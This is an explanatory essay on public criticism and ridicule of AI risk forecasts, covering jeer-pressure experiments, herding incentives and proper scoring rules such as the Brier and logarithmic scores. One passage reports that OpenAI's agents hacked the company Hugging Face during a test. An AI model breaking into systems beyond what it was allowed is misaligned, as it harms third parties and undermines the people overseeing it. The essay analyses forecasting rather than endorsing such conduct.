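# Public Criticism of AI Risk Forecasts and the Fairness of Judging Them in Hindsight

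## What AI risk forecasts say and who criticises them

Forecasts about AI risk are claims about how soon artificial intelligence will match or exceed human abilities, how it will get there, and whether it will cause vast harm, up to human extinction. A claim about the future counts as a forecast if it states or implies a probability. Philosophers and computer scientists have made such claims for decades. Most of the predicted events still lie ahead, so people argue over the forecasts, and often laugh at them, long before anyone can tell whether they are right.

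Public argument over AI risk forecasts intensified in the autumn of 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), backed him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), a sceptic's essay on the episode, says hardly anyone asked where such claims come from. That criticism is fair, and where they come from depends on the type of claim.

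### Four kinds of claim

People in these arguments say "timelines" or "doom" and may mean any of four things.

One kind of forecast gives a date by which AI will reach some capability. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human team in the world without AI. Even after 2027 ends, graders could disagree about whether the forecast came true, because the definition depends on what a company would prefer in a choice it may never face.

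Loosely worded forecasts are even harder to judge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in 2023 that a model that seems like "a generally well educated human" during an hour's conversation could arrive in two or three years, a remark that resurfaced in the forum discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025). That period ends in 2026, but anyone grading the forecast must still decide how close the resemblance has to be and what probability he meant by "could". The term AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across most intellectual work) is also imprecise. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, reports that the forecaster Misha Yagudin knows of at least five ways to define it. Correctly predicting what AI can do is also different from correctly predicting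 its effects. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* (2026), the writer Richard Hanania grants that those who predicted very fast improvement "have clearly been correct", then asks where the growth and the job losses are.

A different claim concerns the path AI development will take. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, posted that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the post with approval. Sacks described the narratives as predicting a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything. He saw the reverse happening, with leading models performing similarly on benchmarks, companies repeatedly overtaking one another, and models specialising.

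Predictions of a rapid take-off are easy to judge too early because the evidence arrives gradually. AI companies kept overtaking one another in 2025, which showed that none had achieved a rapid take-off by then. But someone who expected the take-off to begin in 2027 would also have predicted that the companies would stay close together in 2025. Sacks acknowledged that "this could change", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. Fifteen months later METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. These figures bear on whether AI accelerates its own development, but they don't settle whether one company will pull away from the rest.

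Other forecasts give the probability of a catastrophe, as Hubinger's does. Someone who says "above 10%" may still be almost 90% confident that humanity will be here in ten years, so its survival to 2036 would hardly refute the forecast. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI misalignment will have ended normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war. He therefore considers it about four times as likely that this will not have happened by November 2027.

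Suppose, as *Hurdles* does, that the true chance of a worldwide pandemic is 2% a year. The average wait for one is then fifty years, and the chance of going at least ten years without one is about 82%. Until a pandemic comes, a forecaster who says 0% every year has a better record than one who correctly says 2%, so the correct forecaster should expect to look like an alarmist for a long time.

The remaining kind of forecast is a warning about what will happen if people ignore it. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put theirs in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The warning would be refuted only if somebody built superintelligence and people survived. If somebody builds it and the warning is true, nobody will be left to confirm it. If governments heed the warning and prevent superintelligence from being built,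 it will never be tested. *Hurdles* describes this as a prevention paradox, and adds that some positions on AI make no short-term prediction that their holders will bet on, and so remain unfalsifiable until the disaster happens.

Confusing these claims can lead readers to misjudge a forecast. After the November 2026 update, Eli Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity "might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months". An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon remarked that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others to mean something much milder. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the exchange in his newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), lists half a dozen separate timelines, including the time until a system has some capability, the time until human decisions can no longer change the course of events, and the time until everyone is dead.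 If humanity is still alive at the end of 2027, readers who took Lifland's warning as a forecast of extinction will judge him by a claim he did not make.

### The vocabulary of a forecast

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when some level of AI arrives. It gives each possible date a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%. For example, a forecaster might put 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028, 12% on 2029, 10% on 2030, 28% spread evenly over the next ten years, and 15% on later or never. Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. Her median, the date by which she gives a 50% chance of arrival, falls in 2030, because her probabilities add up to 47% by the end of 2029 and 57% by the end of 2030. Both numbers describe the same belief. If the AI doesn't arrive in 2027, her most likely year will have been wrong, but she had given that outcome an 80% chance.

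When the scenario AI 2027 came out in April 2025, the forecast of its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had a mode of 2027 and a median of 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) explained at the time. In a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI 2027 team says the *Washington Post* later compared the old mode with his new median, and concedes that the team had not made the relevant figures prominent.

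A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and it need not match the writer's median forecast. Lifland described the method on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026). He and his co-authors tried to make the main points as likely as they could, then added details they knew were individually improbable, such as the exact goals an AI would have. Ten independent details that are each 70% likely have only about a 3% chance of all coming true, so finding a wrong detail in a scenario is easy and proves little.

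A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition holds. Lifland and his colleagues gave their 2027 date on the condition that there would be no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments do slow down, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. The same post urges them to slow down, so if they follow its advice, the forecast can't be tested.

Even once its outcome is known, a forecast is weak evidence about the reasoning behind it. A gambler who gives a die a five in six chance of not landing on six has reasoned correctly even if it lands on six. It is harder to spot a correct forecast that was based on poor reasoning. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) revisits a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Their date for a passable high-school history essay, 2023, was exactly right, but they were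 too early on six milestones and too late on another six.

Grace repeated the survey in 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents, but the forecasts were no longer accurate. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT came out and met five milestones that the panel had placed four to ten years away. The panel also predicted that AI would reach a poker milestone in 2027, though a program had already reached it in 2019. Alexander suspects that many respondents name a number of years that sounds reasonable. Someone who always answers "six years" will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the event happens in 2023, the first answer looks prescient and the second foolish, though the same habit produced both. The data partly support him. Predicted dates slipped by a median of three years between the surveys, halfway between the six expected from pure habit and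 the zero expected from a steady belief. The 2016 survey had already shown that answers depended on wording, since two versions of what was meant to be the same question about human-level AI produced medians of 2061 and 2138.

### Who criticises whom

People who agree on little else mock the warnings. Sacks later cast the people who warn as a lobby against the industry, blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public dislike of AI, according to Roytburg's *Fortune* article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). Sacks's White House colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote in December 2025 that "timelines keep expanding", but eleven months later the AI Futures Project's timelines had shortened sharply. From the left, the technology critic Paris Marx treats the apocalypse story as advertising for the industry, calling it a "science fictional storyline" that inflates the companies' products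 and hides their more ordinary harms. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that he got a laugh at Marx's book talk when he asked why campaigners against extinction and campaigners against data centres have so little to do with each other.

People who expected AI early can be just as sharp with those who did not. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander lists doubts that the psychologist expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023 about whether language models would keep improving, and compares them with the later models. Mowshowitz is impatient even with people who now agree with him, asking "Were you not paying attention?" of those who shortened their timelines only after METR's estimate.

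Safety researchers also criticise one another, sometimes more harshly than they criticise outsiders. Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career, and that his estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. In December 2025 Yudkowsky criticised the foundation Open Philanthropy in the forum thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Open Philanthropy had sponsored the 2020 biological anchors report, which gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI (AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's). A commenter replied that it was not obvious whose timelines looked worse in hindsight. In 2017 Yudkowsky had bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by the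 start of 2030. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things, and complained of people who trade "their stupid little timelines as if they were astrological signs".

Sceptics get misread by their own side as well. After Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" in 2025, readers cited it as proof that AI would amount to nothing, and the two had to explain that "normal" did not mean "trivial". Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) teased them for the clarification. The list also includes the magazine's own editor, who had declared that the safety movement loses every major policy fight. The next day, the movement won one in the US Senate.

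### Ridicule, criticism and grading

These attacks differ in how much they give the target to answer. Ridicule lowers a speaker's standing without giving them an argument to respond to. The laugh at the book talk was ridicule, and so was Roon's reply of "bro what" when Kokotajlo said that his timelines had been longer than 2027 even when AI 2027 came out. The reply implies a reasonable objection (why put the year in the title?), but readers have to work it out themselves.

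A reasoned critic identifies a premise or an inference and explains why it fails, which is possible before the outcome is known. Sacks sneers in his post on take-off, but the post still counts as reasoned criticism because he names an expectation and lists observations against it. Alexander's letter mixes reasoned criticism with mockery. Pinker holds that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated upwards, since any system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replies that each generation of GPT has been better than the last, and cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. He also jokes that Californian law forbids a duel and says he looks forward to watching Pinker "squirm", neither of which supports his argument.

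Formal grading specifies the claim, the outcome and the rule for comparing them. If the forecaster gave probabilities, the rule can be a mathematical score. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (Luu, 2026) grades one of the most cited AI sceptics without such a score. It compares Zitron's November 2024 remark that Meta was "kind of a dying company" with Meta's revenue, which rose from $165 billion that year to $201 billion the next. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) grades forecasts over eighteen months by superforecasters (people with an exceptional record on geopolitical questions), AI researchers, company heads and Todd himself. Nearly all expected slower progress than occurred, and only the company heads expected slightly faster progress. However, these results cover only one eighteen-month period, and when progress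 is fast, anyone inclined to guess high will look accurate.

A list of forecasts can also easily look like a scorecard without being one. The anonymous website *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) gives each forecast a date, a deadline and a verdict, starting with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. The only verdicts are "falsified" and "open". Because the site has no category for forecasts that came true, it can show that people have been wrong about AI but not how often.

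One critic of AI 2027 published his own forecasts in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), beginning with the prediction that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of 2027. He writes that he had been looking forward to gloating that Christmas, until he realised that it "doesn't count" unless he registered a prediction of his own. Events can now prove him wrong, unlike a critic who only mocks the forecast.

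All of these disputes raise two questions. The first is how public criticism, especially ridicule, affects forecasters and their audiences. The second is when later events are a fair test of an earlier forecast.

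## What public ridicule does to forecasters and their audience

Ridicule can affect its target, the people who join in and the people who watch. Psychologists have studied the watchers most closely, and this group matters a great deal in the argument over AI. When a White House official mocks a forecaster, many other researchers see the post, including some who have not yet published their own timelines.

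### Watching someone get laughed at

The psychologists Leslie Janes and James Olson coined the term "jeer pressure" for the inhibition people may feel after watching someone mock another person. They published two experiments on it in 2000 and describe them again in *Is It You or Is It Me?* (2010). In one, participants watched an eight-minute video of a stand-up comedian. Some saw him joke at another man's expense, some saw him tell the same jokes about himself, and the rest heard jokes with no target. Participants then rated four cartoons on a sheet that already showed scores, supposedly from earlier participants. The researchers had invented these scores, giving the funniest cartoons the lowest marks. People who had watched the comedian mock someone else followed the false scores more closely than the other two groups did.

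Participants also tossed rings at a peg and chose where to stand. Those who had watched the comedian mock someone else more often stood very close or very far away. Psychologists treat both choices as signs of a fear of failure, because people can hardly miss from very close and have an excuse for missing from very far away. Forecasters can similarly say that AI "might" transform the economy someday, which can hardly be proved wrong, or choose a date sixty years away, which few people will be around to check.

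The other experiment replaced the comedian with a lesson on changing a bicycle tyre, in which the instructor kept making mistakes. Conformity and fear of failure rose when his assistant mocked him, but not when he made the same remarks about himself. Participants also decided as fast as they could whether strings of letters were real words. Those who had heard the assistant's mockery were quicker to recognise words such as "humiliated", which suggests that rejection was on their minds. Once Janes and Olson controlled for recognition speed, the difference in fear of failure disappeared, but the difference in conformity remained. They suspect that people conformed to avoid standing out, which need not involve fear of rejection.

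Neither the comedian nor the assistant could have mocked the viewers, so Janes and Olson expect stronger effects in real life, where the viewer could be the next target. That is plausible, but people lose nothing by agreeing with a stranger about a cartoon. A researcher who has worked on AI for years may be harder to sway, because she has her own evidence and colleagues who know her views. The experiments also measured behaviour shortly after the video, so they don't show whether jeer pressure lasts for a week, let alone a career. Mockery also didn't reduce the number or originality of the uses that participants could think of for a brick. Janes and Olson offer several explanations, including a poor test, but it is at least possible that ridicule changes what people are willing to say more than what they can think of.

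In a third experiment, students respected a professor who made fun of himself during a poetry lesson more than one who made fun of somebody else, and the self-mocking professor's students did better on a creativity test afterwards. Forecasters who laugh at their own errors, as Transformer's editor did by including himself in its list of bad takes, may therefore lose less respect than they fear.

Mockery doesn't always damage the target's reputation. Janes and Olson describe experiments in which people heard jokes about lawyers or about men and thought no worse of either group. But people who recited disparaging jokes about Newfoundlanders later expressed more negative stereotypes of them. If the same applies to AI forecasters, reposting a joke about "doomers" may harm a person's view of them more than reading it does.

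People also learn norms by watching how others react. *Shame broadcasts social norms* (Schaumberg and Skowronek, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people inferred norms from a group's anger at someone, and tests whether onlookers also infer them from a person's visible shame. A newcomer who sees experts laugh at a forecast of AGI by 2030 may well conclude that respectable people don't give such dates, without learning why the date is wrong.

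### Safe forecasts and attention-seeking ones

A forecaster who cares about her reputation has reason to stay close to the consensus even without public ridicule. John Maynard Keynes observed in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explains why with a model in which two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which. Smart managers tend to receive the same useful information because they are observing the same facts, while dumb managers receive unrelated noise. An employer who sees both managers make the same choice will therefore think it more likely that both are smart. This gives the second manager a reason to copy the first even when his own information points the other way. If the investment then fails, they share the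 blame.

In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed that forecasters who want to seem well informed have a reason to shift their forecasts toward the consensus if readers assume they are honest. Suppose that everyone expects AGI in 2040 and one forecaster's private research points to 2030. If she trusts the consensus and her research equally, her honest forecast is 2035. Readers who assume she is honest can infer from it that her research pointed to 2030, which she now expects to turn out five years too early. She would seem better informed if they believed it had pointed to 2035. An honest forecaster with that research would announce the midpoint between 2035 and 2040, so she announces 2037 or 2038.

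Once readers understand this incentive, they stop taking her date at face value. In the model's resulting equilibrium, forecasts are vague but lean neither early nor late. This is a reason against assuming that every cautious forecaster is hiding an early date, and against subtracting a few years to correct for it.

The same paper shows how the incentive reverses when only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize. If most rivals name dates near 2040, anyone who is right about 2040 shares the credit with many others. The forecaster in the example then does better by naming a date earlier than her honest 2035, because although she is less likely to be right, she will win alone if she is.

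AI forecasters probably face both incentives. A grant committee may prefer a sober date, while podcast hosts and publishers want a startling one. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that "doomsday noise" has drowned out many calmer predictions and made AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be. Marcus also wants much more work on AI safety and thinks that even ten to twenty years "is not a lot", so he is objecting to the alarming version of a concern he partly shares. The linguist Emily Bender has a related complaint, reported in Prospect, that people inside the industry meet wide-eyed credulity while journalists ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

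Neither complaint shows how much attention an early date attracts. Concern for reputation can push forecasts in either direction, so nobody can tell from a date alone whether its author chose it to please an audience.

Climate science provides evidence of herding towards caution outside a model. *Climate change prediction* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, found that major assessments had underestimated key effects of warming more often than they had overestimated them, even though opponents had long accused climate scientists of alarmism. The researchers call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and discuss predictions about Arctic ozone loss and the West Antarctic ice sheet as examples. However, they attribute the caution largely to scientific norms such as restraint and dispassion, which would operate even if nobody mocked climate scientists. Climate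 assessments also need agreement among large groups of authors, whereas an AI forecaster can publish a forecast alone.

### August 2025

The clearest recent case of officials deriding AI warnings followed the release of GPT-5. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to a "PhD-level expert" in every topic and told a podcaster that it made him feel "useless". It came out in August 2025 with several bugs, and OpenAI cut off access to all its older models without warning, then quickly reversed this. GPT-5 achieved record scores on benchmarks, but many users felt it was worse than earlier models in daily use. Sacks then posted his verdict on "Doomer narratives". Krishnan went further and called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

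For *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (2025), an article in MIT Technology Review, the journalist Garrison Lovely asked 20 people who study or advocate AI safety how they had reacted to all this, and found them neither chastened nor ready to give up. Kokotajlo called the two officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, said that the case for safety "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that even if AGI were merely possible within thirty years, many people should be working on the problem. She put most current estimates between the next few years and twenty years from now. One disappointing product could hardly refute that range, and the boldest claims about GPT-5 had come from Altman, who had a commercial interest in it.

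Most of those Lovely spoke to also said that their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. "Thank God we have more time," the researcher Jeffrey Ladish told him. Forecasters could have moved their dates later honestly, because GPT-5 disappointed them, or less honestly, because they were tired of being mocked, and we can't tell which from interviews. Interviews also miss anyone whom mockery has silenced, since such people are unlikely to discuss AGI with a journalist. The people who did speak included Nobel and Turing prize winners, who can risk looking foolish for a while.

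Kokotajlo worried more about policymakers, and he told Lovely that AI policy seemed to be getting worse. It is hard to say how much the mockery contributed. Sacks was already in his post and had already formed his opinions, and California enacted its AI safety law, SB 53, the month after GPT-5 came out. Not all journalists joined in the mockery. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an Atlantic article from the same August, described the industry's apocalyptic voices as "harder to dismiss".

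A year later, sceptics of AI risk were the ones being scorned. OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and other companies had admitted to similar break-ins. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) compared the reports to cockroaches, which rarely turn up alone. The insult "denier" covers both people who doubt that AI will cause extinction this decade and people who think AI is harmless. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that by November Kokotajlo was saying the intelligence explosion would be "happening in 2027 after all", and that some former sceptics had partly changed their minds.

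The dates that the disputed forecasts were about had not arrived in either year. Public opinion about who looked ridiculous had followed the latest news, which is some evidence about AI but not nearly enough to settle whether the forecasts were right. Outsiders also had trouble checking the evidence. Mother Jones notes that Anthropic had redacted the most important data behind METR's estimate of its faster progress. When readers can't inspect the data, they have to rely more on who seems credible, and a good joke can easily change their minds about that.

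### What forecasters keep to themselves

There is little evidence that anyone in AI has hidden their views, because people who do so leave few traces. The most specific account comes from one commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, who recalls a private talk in 2018 hosted by roughly two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. According to the commenter, the hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality.

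This is one commenter's memory of an event seven years earlier, and the commenter says confidentiality still prevents naming anyone. The hosts reportedly feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important enough to get involved in, without concluding that it was dangerous. In this account, they didn't give fear of ridicule as a reason. If the account is right, the public record of 2018 understates how seriously some well-placed people took an early arrival of AGI.

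Another participant in the thread replied that they wished people would more often publish hashes of the beliefs they can't reveal. A hash is a short code that a computer derives from a text. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from the code, but anyone who later sees the text can confirm that it matches. If the hosts had published a hash of their beliefs in 2018, they could have proved in 2025 what those beliefs were without revealing them in between. But someone could publish hashes of several contradictory forecasts and reveal only the one that came true, so forecasters would have to commit to revealing all of them.

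Money can also discourage unusual views, and less visibly than mockery does. Yudkowsky suspects that respectability shaped Open Philanthropy's 2020 biological anchors report, and some participants in the thread discussed whether researchers also changed their views to please the foundation. One of them, who had worked at a Berkeley research centre it funded, once asked a foundation employee for their opinion on a question. He was frustrated when the employee refused to give it because they didn't want grantees to adapt to their views. He concedes that researchers may have conformed anyway and that some communities deferred heavily to the foundation, though he attributes this more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money.

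The same thread offers some evidence against the cynical view that Open Philanthropy waited until people "no longer make faces at shorter timelines" before publishing early dates. Two months after ChatGPT came out, the foundation published a report by Tom Davidson that implied much shorter timelines than biological anchors had. A commenter who had helped build the report's model says that its basic argument existed by December 2021, and that the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT. Davidson had spent the year in between adding features, collecting feedback and checking the results.

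No published experiment appears to have measured how ridicule affects AI forecasts. An experiment could ask several hundred researchers for their timelines after showing half of them a post that mocks a failed forecast. Half of each group would answer anonymously and half under their own names. If the post shifted only the named answers, it would be making people hide their views, whereas a shift in the anonymous answers too would mean it was changing what they believe. A similar experiment could show some readers a criticism with jokes and others the same criticism without them, then test whether they could state the forecast correctly.

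### Derision among safety researchers

Some of Yudkowsky's own admirers asked whether his contempt for other people's timelines was helping. Two days after he opened the thread on Open Philanthropy, a forum user called k64 asked in *Why does Eliezer make abrasive public comments* (2025) whether he had some strategy or model in which the abrasiveness was good for AI safety. k64 also wondered whether Yudkowsky's institute considers how its public statements make people feel.

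His defenders reply that derision is informative. They argue that a scornful critic is warning readers that a piece of work is so bad that they should not cooperate with it, and that politeness would make the warning weaker and so less accurate. This argument has some merit, because if every reviewer writes "I have some concerns" about both minor slips and worthless work, readers can't tell which is which.

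Critics of public ridicule answer that it can combine a warning, "this work will waste your time", with a threat, "I will treat you the same way if you side with them", and that readers can't easily separate the two. Ridicule can also misinform. An outsider who watched Yudkowsky attack the people behind biological anchors could easily have thought they opposed AI safety, when many of them were working on it full-time.

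The effect of ridicule depends largely on who reads it. One forum critic argued that derision does not persuade its targets, who reject the premises behind it, and that readers who already saw the error don't need it. He said it mainly makes sympathetic readers more confident, because someone they admire sounds sure, and drives away people who had not made up their minds. Another commenter thought the critic had missed Yudkowsky's purpose, which was to diagnose a habit, the preference for moderate-sounding conclusions, for readers who already accepted that the work was bad and wanted to avoid the same mistake. Both could be right, since a public post reaches all of these readers. But the critic relied on his impression of a few people he knows, and nobody has counted the readers Yudkowsky has persuaded or repelled.

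Withholding criticism can also do harm. Yudkowsky wrote in December 2025 that he had thought the title AI 2027 sacrificed credibility, but hadn't objected because he expected no effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained, and that it wasn't his own first choice. A polite private message might have accomplished more than the later scorn.

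Public scorn can still lead to a real exchange of arguments. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate and later admitted that he had not done so to seek the truth. Pinker declined, saying such debates are confrontational, but he wrote an open letter with four arguments against the fear of superintelligence, and Alexander answered them. But Pinker is a famous author with little to fear from a blogger. A graduate student who agreed with him might have seen the same exchange and decided not to write about the subject.

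### Whether ridicule punishes the right forecasts

One argument for ridicule is that it mildly penalizes overconfident forecasters and takes little effort. Checking a hundred-page forecast takes days, which many forecasts don't deserve, while a joke takes seconds. If people could predict the end of the world every year without hurting their reputations, the public would hear many more such predictions.

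There is some evidence that mockery can correct behaviour. Janes and Olson describe a 1981 study in which university students received one of three handouts about their course reading. One used cartoons to ridicule students who skipped the reading, another insulted those students without humour, and a third gently reminded students to do it. Students who received the cartoons scored highest on a surprise quiz. Janes and Olson suggest that ridicule works better than insult partly because its targets can't retaliate without looking like poor sports.

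Those students knew how to escape the joke, and doing so made them better informed. A forecaster mocked for predicting an early date can escape by giving a later one, but this makes her more accurate only if the early date was wrong, and the people mocking her don't yet know whether it was. They can see whether a forecast is unusual or its author gives poor reasons. Mocking forecasters for poor reasons may improve forecasting, but mocking them for unusual forecasts will discourage correct and incorrect forecasts alike.

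Suppose a hundred people have unusual warnings to give and ten of them are right. If ridicule silences them all, the public avoids ninety false alarms but misses ten true warnings. Say each false alarm does one unit of harm, including the loss of trust that follows. If heeding a true warning would prevent five units of harm, ridicule helps on balance, because it prevents ninety units and allows fifty. If heeding one would prevent twenty, the public suffers two hundred units of harm to avoid ninety. The two sides of the AI debate disagree about both the share of warnings that are right and the harm a true one could prevent. Since anyone can claim that the stakes are enormous, the arithmetic doesn't justify listening to everyone who does.

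Some critics dismiss a forecast without engaging with it at all. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, traces the belief in imminent upheaval partly to frustration with ordinary life and partly to the natural feeling that one's own era is special. He says he isn't judging anyone's character and has to resist the same feeling himself. He may be right about the psychology, but people would be just as prone to that feeling in a decade when AI really did transform the world, so his diagnosis is little help in judging whether we are in one.

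Mockers may also overrate their own usefulness. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are We Right about How Effective Mockery Is?* suggests that people mock because it is fun, find that awkward to admit, and cite its good effects as an excuse. This is a guess, but it fits some of the mockery over AI. In November 2025 critics laughed at Kokotajlo for moving his forecast to a later date, although forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, and ridiculing them for it encourages them to defend their old numbers.

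A critic who wants to punish overconfidence has to look at how confident the forecaster was. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone sounds almost as outlandish to most people as someone who gives it 95%, but the two have made very different claims. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside a lab a 10% "p(doom)", or probability of catastrophe, can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with those odds of crashing. A critic can fairly ask where the 10% comes from, but mocking it as a confident prophecy punishes the forecaster for a claim she didn't make. Krishnan, who declared imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" in the month of one disappointing launch, expressed far more certainty than she did.

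## What one outcome can show about a probability

Suppose two forecasters agree on a definition of AGI but disagree about how likely it is to arrive by the end of 2030. Forecaster A gives it a 10% chance and forecaster B gives it 40%. The date passes without AGI. Both forecasters thought this was the more likely outcome, though many people would say that A was right and B was wrong. The result does favour A, by a factor of 1.5, because A gave a 90% chance to what happened and B gave it 60%.

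### Two ways to score a probability

Meteorologists faced this problem long before debates about AI timelines. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that forecasters could "hedge" by choosing the forecast likely to score well, which was often easier than predicting the weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier proposed a score that would give forecasters no reason to hedge.

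The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A's score is 0.1² = 0.01 and B's is 0.4² = 0.16. If AGI had arrived, A would have scored 0.81 and B 0.36. Brier's original formula also adds the squared difference for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score. For a series of questions, graders average the scores.

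The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A gave 90% to "no AGI by the end of 2030" and scores 0.15 bits, while B gave it 60% and scores 0.74. If AGI had arrived, A would have scored 3.32 bits and B 1.32. Both scores are widely used. According to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, a similar site, uses the logarithmic score.

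Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Say that A really believes 10% but is considering announcing some other probability, p. She expects a penalty of (1 − p)² with a 10% chance and a penalty of p² with a 90% chance. Her expected Brier score is therefore

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9p² = (p − 0.1)² + 0.09.

She cannot change the 0.09, and the other term is zero only if she announces 10%. Her expected logarithmic score is −0.1 log p − 0.9 log(1 − p), which is lowest when 0.1/p equals 0.9/(1 − p). This also happens at 10%.

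A simpler score, the absolute difference between probability and outcome, gives forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. If they announced a probability of p, A's expected penalty would be 0.1 + 0.8p and B's would be 0.4 + 0.2p, so both would do best to announce 0%. Two people who disagree by a factor of four would then publish the same forecast, and both would have overstated their confidence.

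Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, found a similar failure in 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts' uncertainty ranges were too narrow. They varied the width of the ranges to see which scored best. Under the logarithmic score, the best width was 2.4 times the original. Under an improper score that leaves out the logarithm, it was a twentieth of the original, so maximising that score would have made overconfident forecasts far more overconfident.

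Proper scores can still rank forecasters differently when none of them is exactly right. If ten out of a hundred possible events happen and B gives each a 40% chance, his average Brier score is 0.18. Someone who gives each a 0% chance scores 0.10 and beats him. Under the logarithmic score, the person who said 0% gets an infinite penalty as soon as one of the events happens, and B wins. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such reversals can persist even with unlimited data, so graders have to choose the score that suits their purpose. For rare disasters the logarithmic score seems better, since anyone who relied on a forecast of 0% would have taken no precautions. However, under this score a single careless 0% can ruin an otherwise excellent record.

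### From a score to a degree of trust

The likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to what happened, shows how far readers should change their minds. Here it is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in A's favour. A's Brier score is sixteen times better than B's, but this doesn't make her forecast sixteen times more credible.

AGI's absence shifts the odds towards A by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so a reader who first trusted A's 10% and B's 40% equally ends at 60:40 for A. A reader who began at 3 to 1 for B ends at 2 to 1 for B, and can reasonably still trust B more. If AGI had arrived, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.1 = 4 in B's favour, and equal trust would have become 80:20 for B. AGI's arrival would have changed readers' odds much more than its absence did because both forecasters thought it unlikely.

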